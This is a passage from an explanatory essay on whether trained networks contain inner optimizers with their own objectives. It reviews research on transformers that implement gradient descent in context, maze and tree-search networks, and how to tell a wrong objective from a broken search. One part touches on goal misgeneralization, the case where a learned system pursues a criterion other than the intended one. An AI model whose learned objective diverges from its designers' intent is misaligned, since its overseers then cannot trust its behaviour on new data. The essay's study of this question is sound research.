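L_t adds up the squared errors that Φ would have made at every step so far. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so it gives the same loss as the example above. Von Oswald and colleagues call L_t the mesa-objective. It differs from the base objective, which averages errors over many sequences and is used in training to set the network's weights. L_t depends on a single sequence and is used to choose Φ, which exists only in the network's activations while it processes that sequence.

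Their Proposition 1 assumes that the vector at each position already holds the current element, the preceding element and a first guess at the next one. According to the proposition, some set of weights then makes one linear attention layer change every guess exactly as a gradient step on L_t would. The layer combines the initial model's errors at earlier steps, and errors from steps that started from an element similar to the current one count more. It does this for all positions in parallel, even though each position has its own loss.

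Deeper networks need something else. A position can't see the ones after it, so stacking this layer gives a biased and probably slower algorithm than ordinary gradient descent. Proposition 2 describes an alternative in which the early layers rescale the current element first. In our example, the sum of the squared x-values is 5. Dividing the new x by 5 gives 0.6, and a single step of size 1 then gives 2·1·0.6 + 4·2·0.6 = 6, the exact answer. For vectors the division becomes a matrix inverse, which a stack of layers can approximate a little at a time. (This kind of rescaling is known as preconditioning.)

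### What trained networks turned out to do

The propositions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with ten examples and its own randomly drawn true weights, so there was no answer to memorize. On 10,000 new problems, the layer and one step of gradient descent at the best step size made nearly identical predictions and responded in the same way to small changes in the test input.

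The researchers also found that, after a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. Averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. Although the layer had run only once in training, applying it several times in a row, with some damping, lowered the error just as repeated gradient steps did. Evidence about a network's algorithm is rarely stronger than this, though it covers only this one layer.

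But these networks had trained only on regression from examples. The 2023 work used next-element prediction. In the simplest case, each element was the previous one rotated, plus some noise, with a new random rotation for every sequence. A single linear layer again learned almost exactly one gradient step, starting from a Φ that it had also learned.

Ordinary input doesn't pair each element with the one before it, so a network has to build these pairs itself. To check whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues used probes, which are simple linear calculations trained to recover some quantity from a network's activations. In standard seven-layer transformers, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered element 49 almost perfectly, but did much worse on earlier elements. When each element revealed only part of the underlying state, so that good predictions needed more history,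 the probe could recover elements 46 to 49. The first layer thus seems to assemble a training set that includes as much history as the task requires.

In the later layers, probes for the coming element became more accurate with depth. This fits step-by-step optimization, but it also fits almost any other algorithm that works in stages. Probes for the rescaled element of Proposition 2 are a more specific test, and they also improved with depth. Transformers with three and seven layers reduced their errors over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the networks.

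The most convincing evidence may be a mistake the trained networks made when given labeled regression examples, written out as x, y, x, y and so on. The networks had never trained on regression, yet their errors fell as they saw more examples. But they still treated every pair of neighboring numbers as an example. Our problem becomes the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, which contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). Least squares on those four pairs gives a weight of 1.04 and predicts 3.12, far from 6. In the experiments, plain least squares fitted to the same mistaken pairs had an error curve similar to the networks'. Training a single separator token to put between the examples improved the networks' results considerably.

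### When training finds the gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training reaches this solution under certain conditions. They studied one linear attention layer on sequences in which every coordinate rotates by a fixed angle at each step. They idealized training as a continuous process starting from weights with a simple diagonal pattern. They also required certain averages of products of the first element's coordinates to be zero, which holds, for example, if the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. Under these conditions, training converges to weights that carry out one gradient step on L_t, starting from Φ = 0.

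The resulting optimizer can still be a bad predictor. If the first elements come from a normal distribution, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the right value, however long the sequence. The problem is that the layer has one step size for all sequences. A coordinate of size x needs a step of 1/x², but training minimizes squared error, in which large coordinates count for much more. With variance σ², it settles on

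$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

which is a fifth of what a coordinate of typical size needs. If every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero coordinate of the same size, one step size suits them all, and the layer learns to predict correctly.

Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that all start with a vector of ones, which violates the condition. They proved that a layer trained on these sequences does not perform plain gradient descent, and their simulations suggested that it performs a preconditioned version instead. So even in a transformer this simple, the learned algorithm depends on the data. The theorem doesn't cover softmax or more than one layer.

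### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

If transformers use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves it exactly ought to do better. That was the reasoning behind the mesa-layer, which the 2023 work introduced. It replaces the attention sum with the output of the best-fitting linear model:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \| v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

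Here k and v are the keys and values, and the last term penalizes large models. In our example, the layer outputs 30/(5 + 1/λ), which is close to 6 when the penalty is small and 5 when 1/λ = 1. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer transformers on all three families of sequences that von Oswald and colleagues tried. This supports their account only weakly, because they generated the sequences from systems that least squares can model well, at least after some preparation of the inputs. A layer with least squares built in would probably do well on such sequences regardless of how ordinary transformers work.

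The layer was also impractical for language. It had to process text one position at a time, and at 400 million parameters it trained about ten times more slowly than its successor. It also predicted text much worse because it couldn't use forget gates, which give older text less weight. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) fixed both problems. Its layer keeps two running totals, which in our example are the sum of xy (10) and the sum of x² (5). It then solves 5q = 3 and outputs 10q = 6. For vectors, it solves the equations with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative procedure that can run for many positions in parallel.

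With a billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training text, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent networks it was compared with, and on average about as well as a transformer with the same overall design. It did better than the transformer near the start of a text and worse later. On tests of recalling information from the input, it scored 42%, compared with 52% for the transformer. Fitting a linear model to the input is therefore useful for predicting real language, but these results don't show that ordinary language models do it.

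In MesaNet, people wrote the solver and chose squared error, while training determines the keys and values, which are the inputs and targets the layer fits. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as training discovering the objectives but not the optimizers. Under the 2019 definition, the solver is therefore an ordinary hand-written search, although part of its criterion is learned, as in AlphaZero.

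MesaNet also has no single objective. Each layer contains several parallel heads, and each head solves its own fitting problem again at every position. These problems differ a good deal. In most layers, one or two heads need more and more solver steps as the text gets longer, while the rest need few. Every head fits one set of activations to another, and none ranks whole answers or outcomes in the world.

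Researchers can change the number of solver steps in MesaNet to test whether extra computation improves its predictions, which is hard to do with a fixed stack of layers. It was trained with 30 steps. Using fewer steps in every head made predictions worse, especially late in a text, but a stopping rule that averaged about nine steps did as well as all 30. So on ordinary text, solving the inner problems better also improves the predictions.

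### Linear layers, GD++ and real language models

Skeptics gave little weight to the exact match in the one-layer case because a single linear attention layer can compute only a narrow class of functions, which includes a gradient step on a linear model. The fit in 2022 was visibly worse with softmax attention.

Von Oswald and colleagues partly answered this in 2023. They took trained softmax transformers and replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy it. When the elements had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first barely changed the loss. The first layer has to pick out one preceding element and ignore the rest, which softmax does well. Softmax layers can therefore learn to behave almost linearly, at least on these sequences.

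Depth caused another difficulty. The 2022 networks with two or five layers beat two or five steps of gradient descent, so they couldn't have been running it. The researchers found that a variant they named GD++ fitted much better. Before each step it transforms every input x by

$$x \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^{\top})\,x$$

where the columns of X are the inputs in the examples and γ is a number to be tuned. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent then has to take steps small enough for the first direction, and makes slow progress in the second. With γ = 0.05, the transformation multiplies the two directions by 0.55 and 0.95, which brings the sums to about 2.7 and 0.9. The imbalance falls from 9:1 to 3:1, and larger steps become safe.

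GD++ was not a standard method, and an algorithm that researchers adjust until it matches a network is weaker evidence than one they predicted beforehand. Still, for five layers they tuned only ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer, which is far fewer than the network's weights. Researchers have also found preconditioning independently. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyzed it mathematically and, according to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), showed that it is the best a single layer can do. In the six-layer linear networks of the 2023 work, a formula with 16 numbers per head described almost everything that 3,200 weights did, but the researchers who found the formula had difficulty interpreting it as an optimizer.

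In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised the most important objection for language models. They pointed out that even if a transformer trained on regression problems can learn gradient descent, this doesn't show that language models trained on text do the same. Their main test uses the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order because it adds up the gradients from all the examples. They gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. This held even for variants of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order.

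Fine-tuning also needed far more data. It reached 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512, which is roughly the accuracy in-context learning reached with a handful. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the task from the examples and then uses what it has already learned. That seems right for capitals, since fitting a line to "France: Paris" would not produce "Cairo".

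Some of their other arguments are weaker. They observed that the hand-built weights are almost all zeros and LLaMA's are not. But only certain products of the weight matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices need not be sparse. They also compared the model with versions of it whose actual weights had been fine-tuned, either all the weights or parts of single layers. But an inner optimizer would adjust some small implicit model, and they couldn't search every place where such a model might be. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

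### Newton's method

Even for regression, gradient descent has a strong rival. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. The version they studied improves an estimate m of the inverse that least squares needs. In our example this inverse is 1/5, and each iteration replaces m with 2m − 5m². The prediction at x = 3 is 30m. If we start from m = 0.1, both methods begin at 3:

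| Stage | Gradient descent predicts | Newton's method predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

At each step, gradient descent halves the fraction of the error that remains, while Newton's method squares that fraction. Gradient descent would need 8 steps to match the fourth Newton prediction and 16 to match the fifth.

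Fu and colleagues trained standard softmax transformers on regression and read off a prediction after every layer. The predictions improved at about the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching roughly three iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The networks also performed well on inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, which slow gradient descent badly. The researchers compared outputs, not weights, and had to train a separate readout for each layer to get its prediction. They later added a note that other researchers had found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts may be closer than they looked.

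Which of the two is right matters little for the question of mesa-objectives, since both methods minimize the same squared error. A third possibility matters more. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that let a linear-attention transformer compute the least-squares answer from a closed formula, with no iteration. In our example, that formula is 10/5 × 3. This construction doesn't show that training produces such a network, but a network like it would give the optimizer's answers with nothing inside that resembles a search.

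### Bayesian conditioning and the return to circuits

Another line of work explains in-context learning without any inner loss. According to Xie and colleagues (2021), whose account Shen and colleagues summarize, a language model infers which of the tasks implicit in its training text the prompt presents, and predicts accordingly. In Bayesian terms, the model uses the prompt as evidence to update a prior learned in training.

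In regression the two accounts are hard to tell apart. If the true slopes come from a normal distribution around zero and the y-values are noisy, the Bayesian prediction in our example is 30/(5 + r), where r is the noise variance divided by the slope variance. The mesa-layer outputs the same value when 1/λ = r. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate this penalized form of least squares, and that it predicts nearly as well as the Bayesian ideal. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks' algorithm as inference under the correct prior.

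Under other priors, least squares and a Bayesian predictor can give different predictions. Suppose every training problem had a slope of either 1 or 4. Given the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), least squares chooses a slope of 2 and predicts 6 at x = 3. A Bayesian predictor would consider only slopes of 1 and 4. Their summed squared errors are 5 and 20, so if there is little noise, it would settle on 1 and predict about 3.

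Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran an experiment of this kind and looked inside the networks. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each next state from the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by working out which of the K chains it comes from, or by counting what has followed the current state so far. Identifying the chain takes less of the sequence than counting does, but it fails on a new chain, where counting still works.

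The networks memorized the chains when K was small and learned to count when it was large. In between, they first learned to count and then gradually switched to memorizing with more training. Gibson and colleagues cut connections one at a time, measured how the predictions changed, and found that the strategies use different circuits. In the counting circuit, the first layer attaches the preceding state to each position, much as in von Oswald's networks. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. After A B A C A B A, it would give B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3. The memorizing circuit condenses the whole sequence into a description of its chain, and this description changes how the later layers respond.

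Those frequencies also minimize the log loss on the transitions already seen. We could therefore write down an inner loss for the counting circuit and say that the network minimizes it, as von Oswald and colleagues do for L_t. But the circuit reaches that minimum by counting, without taking gradient steps or comparing candidate tables. The memorizing circuit, trained on the same kind of loss, doesn't minimize that inner loss, because it is limited to the chains it has memorized.

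The question is still open for large language models. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that it remains unclear whether results from simplified settings carry over even to standard transformers trained on least squares, a much smaller step than extending them to language. More recent proposals have the same gap. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider language models that improve their answers when the prompt contains earlier attempts with scores. They prove that attention can weight those attempts by score as a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so they have to measure how strong it is in pretrained models. If it holds in those models, the criterion being optimized would come from whoever assigns the scores in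 the prompt.

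## What happens when the data change: a wrong objective or a broken search

If a predictor fits a small model to the examples in its input, new data can expose two different faults. The search may still work but use the wrong criterion, or it may use the right criterion but no longer find the best candidate. Alternatively, the network may never have run such an algorithm and only given the same answers as one on familiar data. Only a working search with the wrong criterion would count as a wrong objective under the 2019 framework, but the predictions can be equally bad in all three cases.

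### Two worked cases

Suppose a network has to fit a line y = wx to four examples, with x = 1, 2, 3, 1 and y = 2, 4, 6, 12. The first three points lie exactly on y = 2x, and the last is probably a mistake. Least squares gives

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{40}{15} \approx 2.67$$

The total absolute error, 6|2 − w| + |12 − w|, is lowest at w = 2. At x = 10, least squares predicts 26.7 and least absolute error predicts 20.

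If people wanted a rule that ignores stray points, 26.7 is the wrong answer. But the least-squares search hasn't failed, because a slope of 2.67 gives a total squared error of about 93, compared with 100 for a slope of 2. Searching for longer wouldn't change the result. As with the average and the median, the problem may not have shown up in training, since both criteria pick the same slope whenever the points lie exactly on a line.

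For a broken search, take gradient descent on the squared error. If w* is the best slope, each step changes the remaining error to

$$w_{\text{new}} - w^* = (1 - \eta h)(w - w^*), \qquad h = \sum x^2$$

where η is the step size and h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. With η = 0.5 and h = 1, each step halves the error, and ten steps leave less than a thousandth of it. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a curvature of 5, so each step multiplies the error by −1.5. The slope starts at 0, jumps past the right answer of 2 to 5, swings back to −2.5, and after ten steps is about −113. The error is then about 58 times as large as at the start.

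In this case extra computation makes the answer worse, so the fault could be mistaken for a wrong objective. We can tell the two faults apart by checking how the answer scores on the criterion the network is thought to be using. The slope of 2.67 gives the lowest possible squared error. In the broken search, the squared error rises from 20 to 45 after one step, which does not look like minimizing squared error.

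### When learned gradient descent overshoots

A trained network can break in this way. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) studied a one-layer linear transformer that writes down its intermediate results in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. Its input contains regression examples and a starting guess of zero for the regression weights. The network outputs a better guess, which joins the input for the next round. During training, the researchers showed it sequences of real gradient steps with a fixed step size, so it didn't have to discover the search itself.

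They proved that without intermediate results, such a layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. With ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, their formula gives a loss of about 1.8, compared with 5 for always guessing zero. Networks that wrote down at least ten steps reached a loss close to zero, and their weights matched the ones that carry out gradient descent.

Huang and colleagues also proved how far this carries over to new inputs. They divide the loss by the number of examples, so the curvature in each direction is the variance of the inputs in that direction, which was 1 in training. The trained network still recovers the right weights if every variance λ satisfies

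$$\frac{\delta}{\eta} \leq \lambda \leq \frac{2-\delta}{\eta}$$

for some constant δ above zero. At a step size of 0.5, the upper limit is just under 4. The network can therefore cope with inputs almost twice as spread out as its training inputs, but a curvature of 5 is too much. Their experiments used a step size of 0.4, for which the limit is just under 5. At exactly 5, the error would change sign at every step and never shrink.

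The lower limit is there because gradient descent is slow when the inputs hardly vary. With a variance of 0.01 and a step size of 0.5, ten steps leave 95% of the error. The theorem allows more steps than the network took in training. The extra steps would eventually correct a slow search but make an overshooting one worse.

The theorem doesn't cover cases outside the limits. But if the network carries out gradient steps, the arithmetic of the worked case applies to it. The failures in both directions are capability failures, because the criterion is correct and the search fails.

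A learned search can also fail when the data haven't changed. Zheng and colleagues studied one-layer networks that predict about a fifth of the right value. Such a network takes a single gradient step, which is too short for most sequences, though its outputs alone would also be consistent with aiming at a fifth of the next element. The researchers proved a necessary and sufficient condition for the one step to succeed. It requires, in effect, that every coordinate of a sequence's first element be either zero or one fixed size, which rules out most common distributions.

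By their formula, a network trained on sequences that start with a single nonzero coordinate of size c uses a step size of 1/c². For a sequence that starts with size s, it therefore predicts the right value multiplied by s²/c². This is also a broken search, with predictions that are four times the right value if the size doubles and a quarter of it if the size halves.

### Fitting models from too small a set

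The closest thing to a wrong criterion in this literature is a network that has learned to ignore part of the problem. Suppose the task is to predict y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₂ is zero in every training problem. A network could learn to estimate w₁ and ignore x₂. Given examples where w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, it would predict 3x₁. If the two inputs are independent, this is the best possible prediction from x₁ alone, so the network correctly solves the problem of predicting y from x₁ instead of from both inputs.

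Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyzed the general version of this. In their training problems, the true weights always lie in one r-dimensional subspace (a flat slice through the space of all possible weights). They then tilt this subspace by an angle θ. For the best possible one-layer linear transformer, given unlimited examples, the average squared error becomes

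$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where σ² is the noise in the labels. With five dimensions and no noise, the error is 0 without a tilt, 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, which is as bad as always predicting zero. A small six-layer transformer with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, made the same errors as the formula predicts.

This happens because the layer takes one gradient step and then projects the result onto the subspace it knows from training. In the notation used earlier for the maze network, the score S is fine but the set of candidates C(q) is too small. This is close to having a wrong criterion, since we could also describe the network as giving an infinite penalty to any weights outside the subspace. The restriction also passes one of the tests for an inner objective. A single matrix in the linear layer holds it, so replacing that matrix with one that keeps every direction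 should correct the answers to all such problems at once.

On the other hand, the layer computes its answer by a fixed formula and never compares one set of weights with another. Anyone who accepts nostalgebraist's objection to the regression networks would also say that this layer is a routine with a built-in blind spot and has no objective that could be wrong.

If half the training problems have only w₁ and the other half only w₂, the layer learns to keep both directions, and it can handle weights of 3 and 4 even though no training problem combined the two directions. Kwon and colleagues proved that with enough examples, the error gets arbitrarily close to the noise for every angle in between. A Bayesian who knew how the researchers made the training problems would do worse, because he would consider only one direction or the other. The linear layer can't express an either-or restriction,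 so it generalizes further than a perfect model of its training data would, as the GPT-2-style network also did.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a sharper change in standard ten-layer transformers. They trained 12 networks on regression problems with ten weights, representing each problem's weights as a point on a sphere. They drew each network's training points from a cap around one pole, with caps ranging from 15° to 180°. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. They then tested each network on narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

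Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside their cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on problems unlike any in their training. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135°. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere, which makes the result less impressive. But coverage can't fully explain the result, because the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75%.

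The networks just below the threshold, trained on caps of 90° and 105°, are more informative. When the cap is 90° or more, every problem outside it has the same inputs as a problem inside it, but with the sign of every label reversed. Least squares and gradient descent starting from zero would both reverse the sign of their predictions. These networks did worse on the reversed problems, so they were probably not running either algorithm.

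The specialized networks might instead have fitted the examples with weights from their own cap only, in the same way as the network that leaves out x₂. That would help in training. With few examples, they beat least squares, presumably because they had learned where the weights usually are. But their errors don't match this account exactly. On problems near the opposite pole, an ideal Bayesian predictor can do no better than choose the nearest weights in the cap, and networks trained on caps of at least 45° made smaller errors than that. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would explain the networks' behavior, and it's hard to name a network's criterion when its errors don't match the optimum of any proposed one.

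### A collapse that least squares would not have

Other transformers seem to have no general fitting algorithm. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained 12-layer transformers to continue polynomials from noiseless examples, with a separate network for each degree from 1 to 6. In training, they drew the inputs and coefficients at random from between −1 and 1. In the main tests, they kept the same range for the inputs but widened it for the coefficients.

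Because there is no noise, a few examples determine the polynomial completely. Only the true polynomial brings the squared error, the absolute error or the largest single error to zero, so the choice between these measures can't explain a failure here. Least squares stays exact however large the coefficients are, but the transformers' errors rise so steeply that the paper calls it a "cliff-shaped" collapse.

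The table gives the average squared error for straight lines. For comparison, the last two columns give calculated errors for a predictor that finds the best-fitting line but only considers slopes and intercepts from −1 to 1, and for one that always predicts zero.

| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Best line with coefficients from −1 to 1 | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0 | 0.44 |
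| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 32.4 | 44.4 |

A sound search that covers too few lines would show a similarly sharp drop in performance, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that the network runs no search. Two further tests are more informative.

In one experiment, Naim and colleagues kept the inputs and multiplied all the labels by the same factor. If every label doubles, least squares doubles its prediction, and so does gradient descent starting from zero. The overshooting in the worked case can't occur here, because curvature depends only on the inputs, which haven't changed. But the transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the labels, so broken gradient descent is an unlikely explanation.

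In the other test, they divided the labels in each prompt by their own typical size and scaled the prediction back up afterwards. This should return the coefficients to the range where the network is almost perfect, so the errors should have largely disappeared if the only problem were a restricted set of lines. The same pattern remained, and longer training, wider training ranges and other ways of encoding the numbers didn't remove it.

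The researchers found that two features of the architecture contribute to the error. First, standard transformers rescale their internal state just before producing an output, which puts a fixed limit on how large any prediction can be. Training a network without this step removed the limit, but the error at the widest range was still 36. Second, when the new x was up to nine times larger than in training, the first layer's attention heads concentrated on the equivalent of fewer than two positions in the prompt, on average. A network that uses so few of its examples can't be fitting a line to all of them. But neither forcing the attention to spread out nor training with other kinds of attention helped, so the cause is only partly known.

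These networks could still carry out something like least squares within a narrow range, but they lack an algorithm that applies to any set of examples. Without one, it makes little sense to ask which criterion they follow in new conditions. Huang and colleagues' network probably differs because it had linear attention and its training included every gradient step. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* treats design and training as separate obstacles for standard transformers, because a network whose design can express a precise algorithm may still not learn it from data.

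### A maze solver that fills in dead ends

A path through a maze gives more clues about how a network arrived at it than the single number a regression network outputs. The closest real counterparts to the network in the red-door example are networks trained on the maze task described in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021). Each network receives a picture of a maze with a green start and a red end, and has to mark the best route between them. Its answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

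Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested several networks on mazes unlike their training mazes. The most revealing results came from DT-Net, a recurrent network that other researchers had trained on 50,000 small mazes, 9 by 9 pixels each. DT-Net applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for longer on harder mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 pixels. It couldn't have done that by memorizing small mazes, which might suggest that it searches for the shortest path.

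The evidence points to a simpler method called dead-end filling, which works as follows:

1. Treat every corridor square as open.
2. Find every open square, other than the start and the end, that has at most one open neighbor. These squares are dead ends.
3. Fill them in, as if they were walls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no dead ends left.
5. Output whatever is still open.

Suppose the route from start to end runs through squares A and B, and a side corridor leads from B to C and then D. D has only one open neighbor, so the method fills it in. That turns C into a dead end, so the next round fills in C. B stays open because it still has open neighbors on both sides, and only the route is left.

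This always works in a maze without loops, where exactly one route connects any two squares. None of DT-Net's training mazes had loops. Larger mazes need more repetitions because a side corridor of 40 squares takes 40 rounds to fill.

Dead-end filling makes a recognizable error in a maze with a loop. For example, suppose a ring of eight squares surrounds a block of wall. The route enters the ring at one square and leaves at another, with two squares between them on one side and four on the other. Every square in the ring has at least two open neighbors, so none is a dead end. The method therefore leaves the whole ring open, although the shortest route uses only the shorter side.

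DT-Net makes the same mistake. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. Their outputs, including wrong ones, were identical 98.8% of the time. In mazes with loops, running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions didn't improve its accuracy, as we would expect if it were filling dead ends and had none left to fill.

Dead-end filling decides whether to fill each square by counting the open squares next to it. It never scores a path or compares routes, whether by length or anything else. In a maze with a loop, its output often isn't a single path, so it can't be the best path by any criterion. Saying that the method's objective is to keep every square that isn't part of a dead end only restates what it does, as with the bottle cap. We can therefore use the errors to identify the rule DT-Net follows, but they aren't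 evidence of an objective behind it.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may cause these failures. That description is reasonable if a goal is only a pattern in the outputs. Shah and his co-authors would also ask whether quick tuning could get DT-Net to find a single route through a maze with loops. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on such mazes instead of tuning DT-Net, so their results don't show whether it could.

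Even the match with dead-end filling is incomplete. In all the training mazes, the start was at the end of a corridor. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more repetitions didn't help. Dead-end filling would still have solved these mazes, because it never fills in the start and still removes any side corridors. DT-Net did worse the more corridors led away from the start, sometimes missing a pixel or two and sometimes a large part of the route. The researchers found no pattern in these mistakes, so the mistakes look like a capability failure, in which a rule breaks down in unfamiliar conditions.

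In most mazes, DT-Net's internal state kept jumping back and forth between two points while its output was correct, whereas a search that keeps improving its best candidate should settle once it can't improve any further. PI-Net, another network in the study, always settled but made more mistakes on the largest mazes. So whether a network's state settles is a poor guide to whether it has solved the problem.

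Training on a few mazes with loops greatly improved accuracy. But the new networks were worse at mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers couldn't identify any algorithm the networks followed. One of their designs, IT-Net, sometimes marked a single valid path where DT-Net would have left a loop. In one maze, its path had length 11 when the shortest had length 8. The output alone doesn't show whether the network used a criterion other than length, searched but missed the best path, or didn't search at all.

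None of these tests changed the color of the end square, so they couldn't have shown whether any network was searching for the exit or for something red.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it compares routes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did this for a network that finds paths in trees. A tree here is a set of numbered points joined by branches that fork as they lead away from a root. The network reads a shuffled list of the branches, a goal at the tip of one of them, and the root. It must then output the path from the root to the goal, one point at a time.

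If the network searched down from the root, it might have to explore several branches to find the one that leads to the goal. Going up from the goal involves no choice, because every point has only one parent. For example, suppose the branches lead from 3 to 7, from 7 to 2 and 9, and from 2 to 5, and the goal is 5. The parent of 5 is 2, the parent of 2 is 7, and the parent of 7 is the root, 3. The first step down must therefore be 7, and the network doesn't need to consider 9.

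The six-layer transformer learned to do this. Its first layer stores each point's parent with that point. The network also copies the goal to the position where it will make its prediction, and each of the remaining five layers can then move one step up the tree. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 points each, it produced the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by swapping parts of the computation between trees. If a layer's attention head finds the point a certain number of steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same point in that place. For paths of up to five steps, these swaps left the network's performance almost unchanged. This is much stronger evidence than a match between outputs, and it supports an algorithm that looks up one parent after another without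 scoring any alternatives.

The network nevertheless has a clearly separate target. The researchers could read the goal from the position where the network makes its prediction, and when the prompt gives a different goal, the network climbs from that goal instead. Because a new input is enough to change its target, the network meets the weaker form of the separability standard. It does not meet the search condition of the 2019 definition.

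The network runs out of layers on longer paths. It partly makes up for this by climbing from several other points at once, storing the results at positions in the input that it doesn't otherwise need, and joining the pieces. When the researchers replaced these stored pieces with ones from other trees, predictions got noticeably worse for long paths but hardly changed for short ones.

When the climb doesn't reach far enough, the network uses a rule of thumb, favoring next points that have branches of their own. This often helps, because if the goal is still several steps away, the next point on the path can't be the tip of a branch. When both options have further branches, the rule doesn't distinguish between them, and the network may take a wrong turn. The wrong turn comes from a limit on how far the network can climb, though someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that it prefers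 points with many descendants.

That limit goes away if a network can write down its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task with one-layer transformers, which write out the path from the goal to the root, recognize that they have reached the root, and then reverse the path. The length of the written reasoning, not the number of layers, then determines how far up the tree they can go. But each step up still has only one possible answer, so even a network that solves much deeper trees this way doesn't need to rank paths.

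## Game networks that look ahead: chess and Sokoban

Chess requires choosing between moves, whereas climbing a tree from the goal never involves a choice. A position often has thirty or more legal moves, and giving away the queen can be a blunder or force checkmate, depending on what becomes possible afterwards. Comparing alternatives is therefore more useful for playing chess well in a single pass. Researchers have looked for signs of such comparison in the network behind Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong open-source chess program.

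### A network that predicts a search

The full program plays by searching a tree of possible moves, using a search that people wrote by hand. Its neural network guides the search with two outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that at each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest total of

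$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

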